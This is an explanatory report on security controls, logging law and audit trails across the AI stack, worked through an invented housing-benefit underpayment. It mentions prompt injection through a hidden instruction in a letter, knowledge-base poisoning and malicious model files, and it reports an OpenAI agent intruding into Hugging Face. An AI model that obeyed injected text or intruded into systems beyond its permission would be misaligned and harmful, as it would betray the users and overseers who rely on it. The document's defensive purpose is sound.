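# Security and governance across the AI stack: logging, access control, government PKI and assurance

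## The layers of an AI system and the security functions they share

Besides its model, an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs a building with power and cooling, chips, software to manage the chips, data, a service that runs the model on request, and an application that somebody uses. These layers make up the AI stack. Different organisations usually run different layers, and a fault or an intrusion in any of them can change the application's output. Security and governance across the stack means deciding who may do what at each layer, recording what they did, and giving outsiders good reason to believe that the permissions are enforced and the records are accurate.

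Four functions do most of that work. Identity establishes which person, machine or program is acting. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide what each of them may do. Audit logging keeps a time-ordered record of the security-relevant events in a component. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that someone has checked, that a system meets stated requirements. Governments have a particular stake in identity, because many of them already issue digital credentials to officials, citizens and machines. (US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, so recent federal documents may use either name.)

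### The seven layers

Authors divide the AI stack differently. Microsoft uses three layers: platform, application and usage. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted model into five, starting with model supply and leaving out the building and most of the hardware. These divisions suit their purposes, but an investigator may have to trace an event from a power failure to a payment. Separating the parties who usually hold the controls takes a minimum of about seven layers: facility, hardware, platform, data, model, inference service, and applications and agents.

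The facility is the building with its power, cooling, network lines and guards. A cloud company or a data-centre landlord usually runs it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) reports that large AI sites use tens to hundreds of megawatts and that air alone cannot cool racks much above 20–30 kilowatts, which ties power, heat and water closely together. The paper is about capacity rather than attacks, but this coupling is also a security weakness. Anyone who can alter a cooling setting can take a cluster offline without touching any AI software. A technician with physical access to a rack can also unplug or swap a machine.

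*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) defines hardware as processors, memory chips, networking equipment and other physical components. Chip makers design it, and cloud companies mostly own and operate it. An attacker at this layer would probably target firmware, the low-level software inside a device, because it runs below the level that the operating system checks. A careless operator can also do harm by leaving old firmware in place.

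The platform layer sits above the chips and consists of the reusable software people use to build, deploy and serve AI systems. Who runs it depends on the contract. Under the cloud industry's "shared responsibility" model, as described by the professional body ISACA, the provider handles physical security, infrastructure and the host operating system, while the customer's share of responsibility for guest systems and applications varies with the service it buys. Much of the danger at this layer comes from carelessness. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the main exposures in AI components are services that require no login and leaks of credentials or configuration, which conventional scanners are not tuned to find.

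The data layer includes training material, the examples used to adapt a model, and the documents a system looks up before it answers. The model's developer usually controls the training material, while the organisation deploying the system more often controls the documents. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers added just five malicious texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions of documents and succeeded about 90% of the time. Outdated documents, such as last year's rates, can also cause wrong answers without any attacker.

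A model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights, which its developer produces by training. Anyone who can alter the weights can alter the system's behaviour, and some model files can also run code on the machine that opens them. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of the Hugging Face hub, a public library of models, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious data-loading scripts. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), writing for the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), mention a real case from 2025 in which loading a model file immediately opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine.

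The inference service runs the model and returns answers through an application programming interface (API). The model's developer, a cloud company or a reseller may operate the service, and the operator controls which model answers. Zhou and colleagues report a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers serving four of Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of outputs from Meta's published weights. Compressing a model to save money can also cause such differences, so they don't prove bad faith, but a customer looking at individual answers could not have noticed them.

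Applications and agents sit at the top, and the deploying organisation usually runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through the tools available and observes the outcome. The characteristic weakness of agents is prompt injection. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as one sequence of text, and Zhou and colleagues note that current models have no point at which to enforce the difference between them. A sentence hidden in an uploaded letter can therefore work as an instruction. Broad permissions make the damage worse. Srinivasan and Rao describe an agent integration that gave an attacker access to more than 700 customer environments at the software company Salesforce for ten days without triggering an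 alert.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most ways of establishing identity across these layers rest on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. Different files can share a string, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible strings and no limit on the number of files. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, an explainer from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is therefore not strictly correct when it calls the string unique to the file. Security depends on nobody being able to find two files with the same string, which would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts by brute force. The explainer also lists MD5 and SHA-1 as popular functions, but researchers have produced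 matching pairs for both, so neither is fit for new signatures.

A digital signature uses a private key that the signer keeps secret and a mathematically related public key that anyone may have. The signer hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the message again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists origin, integrity and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed, but does not list secrecy. A signature also does not guarantee that the contents are correct, so a payment order for the wrong sum can still have a valid signature.

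A public key is only a number, so the recipient also needs a certificate to show whose it is. According to NIST's *certificate* entry, a certificate names the key's owner, contains the public key, states how long the certificate is valid and carries the signature of a certificate authority, a trusted body that has checked the owner's identity. One authority may certify another, and the chain ends at a root of trust, which is a key, authority or hardware component that people trust without further proof. Public key infrastructure (PKI) consists of the authorities, rules and software used to issue, check and revoke certificates. Revocation is essential because anyone who steals a copy of a private key can sign as its owner. A government PKI is one that a state runs or governs.

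Authentication checks that whoever presents a credential controls it, and authorisation decides what that person, machine or program may then do. A smart card and PIN may authenticate a caseworker, while a separate rule authorises her to approve payments below a certain amount. NIST's authentication guideline, *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025), allows a system either to use the result of authentication itself or to pass it to another system, which is called federation. A stack with several owners needs some way of passing on these results. Running programs also need their own credentials, called workload identities.

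All of this depends on cryptography, which can weaken. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies, said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. NIST (2026) remains confident in its newer post-quantum standards but urges organisations to adopt them faster. Agencies that must keep signed records for many years have more reason than most to do so, because someone may be able to forge today's signatures by the time a court examines them.

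### How the functions depend on one another

An access control system must identify a caller before it can sensibly decide whether to allow a request. Each decision is worth logging, and the logs give assessors evidence for their judgements. A weakness in one of these functions affects those that depend on it. For example, if twelve programs share one account that can change payment records, the access rules may work as written and the log may be complete, but every entry will show the same account name. An assessor could not tell which program made a given change, even with more logging.

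Logging also depends on access control, because an administrator who can quietly delete log entries can remove the evidence of everything else. Logs benefit from being tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect a later change even if nothing prevented it. Assurance has to cover the identity system and the logging itself, because an assessor who accepts the logs without testing them is mostly reviewing paperwork.

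### An invented case: the wrong benefit payment

A public agency might use an AI agent to settle housing benefit claims. The agent uses a model that a model company developed and offers as an inference service. The model company runs this service on machines rented from a commercial cloud company, and the agency hosts the agent and its documents in the same cloud. A caseworker has delegated authority to the agent to pay any claim below 1,000 euros without asking her. In March a claimant is entitled to 840 euros, but the agent pays 480.

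Several things could have produced that number. The digits may have been swapped. Perhaps 480 euros was last year's rate and the agent read an old table, or a letter in the claimant's file contained text that the model treated as an instruction. An investigator would have to check every layer.

| Layer | Who runs it in this case | What the investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Cloud company | Did a power, cooling or network fault interrupt the work? Who entered the machine hall? |
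| Hardware | Cloud company, using a chip maker's devices | Which machines handled the claim, and what firmware did they run? |
| Platform | Cloud company and agency | Which software versions were live? Who last changed the configuration, and with which credential? |
| Data | Agency | Which rate table and claimant record did the agent read? Who last edited them? |
| Model | Model company | Which version of the weights did the agency approve? Has anyone altered it since? |
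| Inference service | Model company | Did that version answer this request? What text went in and came out? |
| Applications and agents | Agency | What instructions and letters did the model receive? Which tools did the agent use, and on whose authority? |

Even the facility could be the source of the missing 360 euros. A network fault could have moved the agent to a backup copy of its documents that held last year's rates. The agent, the model and the caseworker's permissions would then all have worked as intended, and somebody looking only at the top layer would probably blame the model.

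### Shared functions and the joins between organisations

Each of the three organisations could keep excellent logs and pass a separate audit, and still leave the investigator with no way to show that request 7,001 belonged to this claim or which machine had handled it. The cloud company might identify its entries by machine number, the model company by request number and the agency by case number, each with its own clock and deletion date.

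To share a security function instead of each having a separate control, layers need identifiers that travel with a request from layer to layer, clocks that agree, compatible retention periods, and a consistent way to record who authorised what. They do not need to use the same software. With these common elements, separate audit logs can become an audit trail, in which a reader can follow events and the human decisions behind them. Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign-by-Design*, propose a similar trust and audit layer that spans identity, data, AI and applications. They build it on a blockchain, which they call foundational, but theirs is a position paper without measurements, and the need for common records does not by itself determine which technology to use.

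Attackers have no reason to stay within one layer. Zhou and colleagues sketch an attack on a document-reading application in which a planted web page hijacks the agent, the agent sends its context to an outsider, another customer of the same service infers the application's hidden instructions from response times, and a reseller swaps in a cheaper model. Testing a defence at only one of those points gives little assurance about the whole system. Sharing security functions across layers also carries risk. If one certificate authority vouches for every person, machine and agent in the stack, a compromise of that authority reaches every layer at once.

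In the benefit case, the important boundaries are the API between the agency and the model company, and the point where the model company's inference service depends on the cloud company's machines. At the API, each side sees only half of the event. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split when an agent harms a stranger: the victim sees only the agent's actions, and the model vendor sees only the model calls behind them. The paper cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation, and nobody established where the agent came from until the two investigations connected. The benefits agency is better placed because it knows its vendor and holds the account. The claimant has neither advantage and depends on the agency to ask the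 vendor.

Much of what happens after a failure depends on contracts. CoSAI describes the usual dispute, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) tries to settle accountability beforehand, and *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) highlights its rule that each activity has exactly one accountable party. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides responsibility more finely, with 247 control objectives spread over five roles, according to the alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). Such lists help, but naming the accountable party does not give the agency access to that party's records. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes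 that even the EU AI Act requires a provider to hand over a high-risk system's logs only to the extent that the provider controls them.

Of the 50 technical defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, customers could deploy 20 on their own. The other 30, including every cryptographic or hardware mechanism, needed the provider's cooperation. An agency that wants to verify what happened on the provider's side of the API therefore has to negotiate the means to do so before anything goes wrong. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reviews recent agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found evidence scattered among internal teams, outside platforms and assessors. It recommends a named incident commander and a shared ledger of evidence for high-risk tests. The benefits agency could write similar requirements into its contracts.

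Proposals for securing the whole stack differ mainly in what they rely on for trust. The most conservative is to adapt organisations' existing security controls to each layer. Others rely on a single tamper-evident audit trail, or on government PKI to identify people, machines and agents. Some engineers put more weight on credentials that expire quickly and carry only delegated authority, and some on remote attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of the software it has loaded. Another proposal is to have independent assessors examine the system as a whole. These approaches can be combined. For example, the benefits agency could give its agent a short-lived credential that traces back to a government certificate, log each use in a tamper-evident trail, and pay an assessor to test both.

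## Applying existing security controls to each layer

Organisations have had security controls for software, computers and buildings for decades, and could extend them to AI rather than write a new set. A control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to, such as giving people only the access their jobs require. Organisations usually pick controls from a published catalogue, so that an assessor knows what to look for.

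NIST is the most prominent supporter of this approach. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that an AI system's security is closely linked to that of the infrastructure beneath it, and that existing controls let organisations manage the risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". Established controls already prohibit the common exposures in AI components, services that need no login and unprotected credentials, which supports the argument. Organisations also have staff who know the existing control catalogue, assessors who can test against it and contracts that cite it. A separate catalogue for AI would put the same server under two sets of rules, and the team applying each set could easily assume that the other had dealt with a problem.

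The international and European standards bodies broadly agree with applying existing controls to AI, although they have also written new documents for it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, follows the layout of ISO's older standards for quality and information security, so a company can add it to processes it already runs.

### Four control families and seven layers

US federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and many companies and foreign governments borrow from it. It groups more than a thousand controls and enhancements (stricter additions to a control) into 20 families. An agency rates its system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could do, and starts from the baseline set of controls for that rating. Four of the families cover most of what an investigator needs.

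In the audit and accountability (AU) family, AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log and explain why they would be enough to investigate an incident. AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. Other controls in the family cover timestamps, retention and protection against alteration, though the organisation sets the retention period.

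In the access control family (AC), AC-3 requires the system to enforce its permissions, and AC-6 limits each user or program to the access its task needs (least privilege). The identification and authentication family (IA) has separate controls for staff, devices and software services, with IA-9 covering services. The assessment, authorisation and monitoring family (CA) includes regular assessment of the controls (CA-2), agreements on data exchanged with other systems (CA-3), continuous monitoring (CA-7) and penetration testing (CA-8), in which testers attack the system with permission.

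The table applies one control from each family to the housing benefit case. NIST organizes its AI guidance by type of use rather than by layer, so these entries are illustrations.

| Layer | AU-2: events to log | AC-6: limits on access | IA-9: services that must prove their identity | CA-8: an attack to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Door entries, power faults, changes to cooling settings | Cooling engineers can change temperatures but cannot log in to customers' machines | Management software, before the cooling controller obeys it | Reach the cooling controls from the office network |
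| Hardware | Firmware updates, restarts, machine swaps | Only a small maintenance team can install firmware | The update server, before a machine accepts new firmware | Install an old firmware version with a known flaw |
| Platform | Configuration changes, deployments, use of administrator rights | The account that deploys software cannot delete logs | Each deployment pipeline, under its own credential | Find a service that answers without a login |
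| Data | Edits to the rate table, documents the agent retrieves | The agent can read the rate table but not edit it | The agent's search service, before the document store answers | Plant a false rate table |
| Model | New versions, approvals, each loading of the weights | The inference service can read the weights but not change them | The model store, before a server loads weights from it | Swap the approved weights for an altered copy |
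| Inference service | Each request, with its number, time and model version | Support staff cannot read the agency's requests by default | The agency's agent and the service, to each other | Read another customer's requests |
| Applications and agents | Tool calls, payments, human approvals | The agent can pay housing claims below 1,000 euros and nothing else | The agent, under its own name rather than the caseworker's | Hide an instruction in a claimant's letter |

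None of the 28 entries needs a new type of control, which supports NIST's position. But someone still has to select the controls. The moderate baseline includes AU-2 and AC-6 but omits IA-9 and CA-8, so an agency that stopped at the baseline would have no general duty to make its programs identify themselves to one another.

The last row also contains the hardest case for the view that AI is ordinary software. A hidden instruction in a letter could cause the agent to pay 900 euros to the wrong person. The agent has permission to make payments of that size, so AC-3 works as written and the log shows an authorised payment. Least privilege usefully caps the loss at just under 1,000 euros per claim, but no access rule in the table distinguishes a payment made for proper reasons from one caused by an attacker.

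### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST adapts the catalogue through control overlays, each a selection of controls with added guidance for one kind of system. In 2025 it began a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, following the presidential order of 29 September that introduced the new federal wording. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), documents issued earlier keep their old wording. The new abbreviation could confuse readers because SI was already the catalogue's code for system and information integrity, so SI-4, for example, is a control on system monitoring and is unrelated to superintelligence.

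The project covers five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in the outline it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project page listed no later draft in early December 2026. The final versions are due in 2027 if resources allow, and the overlays for agents come last in the planned order of publication. An agency deploying an agent today therefore has to adapt the controls itself. Use of the overlays will be voluntary.

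The outline is still a useful test of NIST's argument. In it, NIST (2026) works through 11 controls and lists 48 more as candidates. It adds explanatory discussion to all 11 and, for the one on vulnerability scanning, also specifies when to scan, which the original control leaves open. It doesn't rewrite any of the requirements themselves. This suggests that the catalogue can be extended to AI fairly easily, at least to predictive systems such as one that forecasts machine failures or ranks job applicants. The list also includes controls for the facility, covering voltage and alarms for the machine room's environment.

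In its added guidance for AC-6, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities instead of shared ones, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. This would fix the problem of twelve programs sharing one account. Yet the candidate list contains nothing from the identification and authentication family. NIST assumes that organisations already apply the moderate baseline, but that baseline doesn't include IA-9, so the requirement appears only as advice under AC-6. NIST describes the list as incomplete and may well add IA-9.

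Other guidance applies less well to language models. For the control on detecting unauthorised commands, the outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, as websites check form entries for database commands. This is feasible for a column of sensor readings but harder for a claimant's letter read by a language model, because an instruction in ordinary prose has no distinctive form to check for. The planned overlays for generative AI and agents will have to address this problem, and they will be a better test of the approach than the predictive overlay.

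### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The overlays are optional for US agencies, but the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. The benefits agent would almost certainly count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, these logs should help to detect when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the logs must also show at least when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match,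 and the people who verified the result.

Two other articles require logs to be kept. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and Article 26(6) applies to the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefits office. A claimant who was underpaid in March and noticed in November might find that the agency had lawfully deleted the entries, although the agency would have trouble arguing that six months suited a system whose decisions people can appeal.

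The benefits agency built its agent on a bought-in model, so it would probably be both provider and deployer. The model company supplies a component and does not automatically take on the Article 19 duty for the finished system. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the model company promises the agency the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agency could use that agreement to obtain logs, but the Act leaves the details to the two parties.

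None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain all of these articles. Stand-alone systems under Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Cooley, another law firm, says the main reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late.

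According to Modulos, a compliance software company, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cooley's summary gives 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems in general, which could mislead an agency buying a new system. If the benefits agency launched its agent in 2028, the agent would have to comply from the first day.

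### Two draft standards for Article 12

Article 12 does not define the events that a particular system has to log. Two standards are meant to fill that gap. ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to build logging for any AI system, anywhere in the world. The European draft prEN 18229-1 relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and connects the logging to the purposes in Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this arrangement to a 1991 agreement under which the European committee CEN avoids duplicating ISO's technical work.

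The draft international standard that CEN circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025) groups logging triggers into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. A user's request, a software error, drift in the model's behaviour and a manual override could each produce an entry. An entry can include a timestamp, the component it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Developers must document and justify which events they log, and specify what the system does when its log storage fills up. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

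Under CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, the provider identifies hazardous situations and logs the events that would help someone analyse them. It also logs events relevant to substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. The absence of an expected action, such as a caseworker's approval, can also count as an event. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months. For example, a claimant who loses her flat because she was underpaid may not get it back, even if she later receives the missing 360 euros.

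In the benefit case, the European standard would help the agency decide that a change to the rate table matters, because an outdated rate could deprive someone of housing support. The international standard would then guide how the software records the change.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project entry from the German standards body DIN, still lists the European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and its planned publication on 30 May 2027 would leave about six months before the December deadline. Companies that follow it gain a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, so any further delay would leave less time for that before the deadline.

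ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is finished, and CEN's *Information technology* (2026) records its adoption in Europe this year. Its logging control, A.6.2.8, is much less demanding. The organisation must decide at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, including at least when the system is in use. A company could meet that requirement with logs that would be of little help to the benefits investigator.

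### The US federal logging rules

The US government once had a far more exact rule, which the White House budget office issued after attackers reached federal networks through a software update in the SolarWinds intrusion. Memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), set four tiers of logging maturity and listed the data agencies had to collect. They had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Each entry needed, where applicable, a timestamp to the millisecond, a device identifier and a session or transaction number. Agencies also had to publish the structure of logs from software written for them and check closed log files against their hashes.

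*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, on the grounds that some of its requirements had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It names eleven activities that the logs must support, rather than listing fields. These activities include finding out which identity performed an operation and which items somebody accessed, changed or destroyed.

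The new memorandum is inconsistent on log retention. Its baseline sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs, but its maturity model requires only three months at the "Advanced" level and six at the level above. An agency could therefore reach the level the memorandum requires and still miss the baseline.

CISA published the detailed guidance for M-26-14 on 20 August 2026. Barmettler (2026) points out in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that this started the deadlines. Agencies had 90 days to submit a plan and have 320 days, until July 2027, to reach the Advanced level. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the guidance prioritises the usefulness of logs over their volume. A connected log source may be worthless in an incident if its data arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as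 a summary. CISA also wants agencies that use AI to analyse logs to treat the output as derived data and keep it linked to the original record.

The move from M-21-31 to M-26-14 shows that agencies may not be able to afford to follow detailed rules. But the shorter retention period could make investigations harder. An investigator looking into a payment made 14 months ago could have relied on M-21-31 for the logs, but under M-26-14 would need some other records rule to have preserved them.

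### Whether the records can be joined

Adopting every control in the table would not fix the mismatch between the agency's case numbers, the model company's request numbers and the cloud company's machine numbers. All three organisations could comply with AU-2 and AU-3 and keep their separate numbering. Critics of the catalogue approach can fairly object that it establishes whether each organisation has a log, but the investigator needs to know whether records can be matched across the logs.

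The newer documents are not much better. CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires traceability between events only where it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible, and its data model is an optional annex. prEN 18229-1 defines traceability in terms of one AI system's logs and whether that system stayed within its approved version and purpose. Differences in format add to the problem. CSNF, an older industry project on security notifications, found no common format among cloud providers and considered it impractical to ask them all to change. Several large vendors have since backed a shared format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, but two companies that use it can still assign different ID numbers to the same request.

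Defenders of the catalogue can reply that it already contains the missing control, AU-16, on cross-organisational audit logging. AU-16 requires organisations to agree on methods for coordinating audit information that crosses their boundaries, and an enhancement requires them to preserve the identity of the person behind an action. CA-3 calls for documented agreements on exchanges between systems. In a paragraph or two, and without a new catalogue, an overlay for agents could select AU-16 and fill in its blanks with a shared request number, a common time source and a retention period.

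This reply is right about what the catalogue permits, but current practice gives it little support. None of the three baselines includes AU-16, and NIST's outline does not list it as a candidate. M-21-31 would not have linked the records either, despite its long list of fields. It required a transaction number but did not require one system to pass that number to the next, and its "unique event identifier" was a code for each type of event rather than each occurrence. M-26-14 covers systems that third parties operate on an agency's behalf, which helps with a dedicated contractor, but it is less clear how it applies to a model company that sells the same API to thousands of customers.

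For now, the benefits agency would have to write the terms itself. It could generate a number for each request, require the model company to log that number with the model version and the machine used, and require the cloud company to keep matching machine records for as long as claimants can appeal. The investigator could then trace the 480-euro payment from the caseworker's delegation to the hardware. She would still have to trust that the model company had not edited its entry for request 7,001, because the company's own administrators run the protection against log alteration that AU-9 requires.

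## Keeping one tamper-evident audit trail across all layers

The benefits investigator still needs records that she can join together and that nobody can edit without detection. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) concentrates on joining them. It proposes a thin layer of software that collects events from the tools an organisation already uses and puts them in one time-ordered trail, alongside the human decisions that allowed them.

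### Recording events and decisions together

Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was live, what instructions it had, and whether anyone had approved a late fix. Those facts are usually scattered across training tools, configuration files and emails. Developers' tools record settings and test scores but often leave out who accepted a risk and why. Published model cards describe a model only at its release.

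The proposed trail therefore includes decisions as well as technical events. An approval permits something, such as a release or the use of a dataset. A waiver exempts someone from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation here is a formal statement, for example that a licence covers the intended use, not the remote attestation of hardware.

| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions | Who would record them in the benefit case |
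|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Sources and licences of the training text, filtering steps, training settings, versions produced | Approval to start training, exceptions for particular sources, terms of release | Model company |
| Choice of model | Name, version, where the agency obtained it | Permission to proceed, intended and excluded uses, a named owner | Agency |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Data versions, training runs, changes to prompts and search indexes, test results | Approval of the data, decision to release and its conditions | Agency |
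| Deployment | Version now live, its configuration, tools and safety filters | Go-live decision, limits on scope, who may reverse it | Agency |
| Operation | Requests and responses (as hashes or summaries), changes in behaviour, filter alarms, incidents | Response to each incident, suspension, approval of updates | Agency and model company |

Small pieces of code called emitters produce the technical entries. They might run in the training software, in the system that deploys new versions, and in front of the inference service. People record decisions through a form with fields for the owner, the reason, the systems covered and any conditions. All entries go to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. The store can be a database with write-once settings, files with outside timestamps, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations.

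An organisation that won't share its raw entries can publish a signed pointer instead. The pointer gives an entry's location and number, plus a few harmless fields such as the model version and a file hash. This would suit the model company, which is unlikely to share its training records with a benefits office.

Auditors can use an interface to check that the trail is intact, rebuild the history of one model or deployment, compare two releases, and export the entries relevant to a case. The system can also log each export to record who has read what. A sector can add its own rules in a profile. For high-risk systems, a profile might require an approval before every deployment, and software could then flag any deployment that lacks one.

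The stages in the table follow the life of a model, so they do not cover the bottom of the stack. Ojewale and colleagues list no events for firmware updates, machine swaps or power failures. Their design allows such events, but the cloud company would have to write emitters for its own equipment and label the entries with the customer's deployment number.

### A record of the 480-euro payment

The common format has twelve fields, including an optional signature. The record below applies the format to the underpayment, assuming the agent had read last year's rate table. The values are fictional. The event type is also fictional, because Ojewale and colleagues do not list one for payments.

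| Field | Value | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | agency-0093418 | This entry |
| timestamp | 2027-03-16T10:42:07.315Z | Other events at the same time |
| system | housing-agent | The application's other entries |
| actor | agent:housing-payments | The agent's own credential |
| event_type | PaymentSent | Other payments |
| model_id | vendor-model-4.2 | The model company's entry for this version, and the agency's approval of it |
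| dataset_id | housing-rates-2026 | The registration of this rate table |
| deployment_id | housing-prod-12 | The go-live approval, its conditions and any waivers |
| details | Claim HB-20418; model request 7001; 480 euros; delegation D-311, limit 1,000 euros | The claimant's file, the model company's log and the caseworker |
| prev_hash | 5e1c…a7 | The entry before this one |
| curr_hash | b90f…3d | The entry after this one |
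| sig | Signature of the agency's logging service | The service's certificate |

Searching for the dataset number brings up the entry that registered the table, which records the table's version and the official who loaded it. The model number brings up the model company's signed pointer, which gives the hash of the weights. The deployment number brings up the release approval, in which the head of housing benefits allowed the agent to go live on condition that it used the 2027 rates.

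If the cloud company labels its entries with the same deployment number, the search also finds a network fault at 10:38 that switched the agent to its backup documents. A waiver from January had excused the backup copy from updates until April. The investigator now knows which table the agent read, how it came to read it and who accepted the risk. She would still have to test whether the table caused the error, perhaps by rerunning the claim with the 2027 rates. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail records the order of events but not their causes.

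Request number 7,001 is in the details field because the common format has no separate field for it. This is a weakness in a trail meant to span organisations, because the core format doesn't require the model company to record the same number. A profile for agents could make recording it mandatory.

An agent's audit trail also needs a fuller description of each action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records eight things: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the documents used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. Recording the proposal separately from the command would help here. If the model had proposed 840 euros and the payment tool had sent 480, the fault would lie between the proposal and the payment, and the investigator could stop looking at the rate table.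 The record leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and vendors may forbid customers to log it.

Structured fields also make the records easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of ordinary logs for the relevant policy check returned 79 entries, of which only one was correct. A query on the policy field returned only the correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so real investigators may see a smaller improvement.

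Ojewale and colleagues have also written a small Python library to try out their design. Developers can log each training run by adding a few lines to the training script. The library can also log hashes of a web service's requests and responses, and it gives compliance staff a command for entering approvals, waivers and attestations. A checking function replays the log and reports the first entry that does not fit. The library shows that ordinary tools can feed one trail with few code changes. It does not test the exchange between organisations, because it writes everything to a single local file, and they report no trial with auditors or at production scale.

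### Making edits detectable

The library protects its file with a hash chain. Each entry eᵢ has a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Suppose the model company keeps such a log and request 7,001 is its 7,001st entry. If someone changes 480 to 840 in that entry, its hash no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

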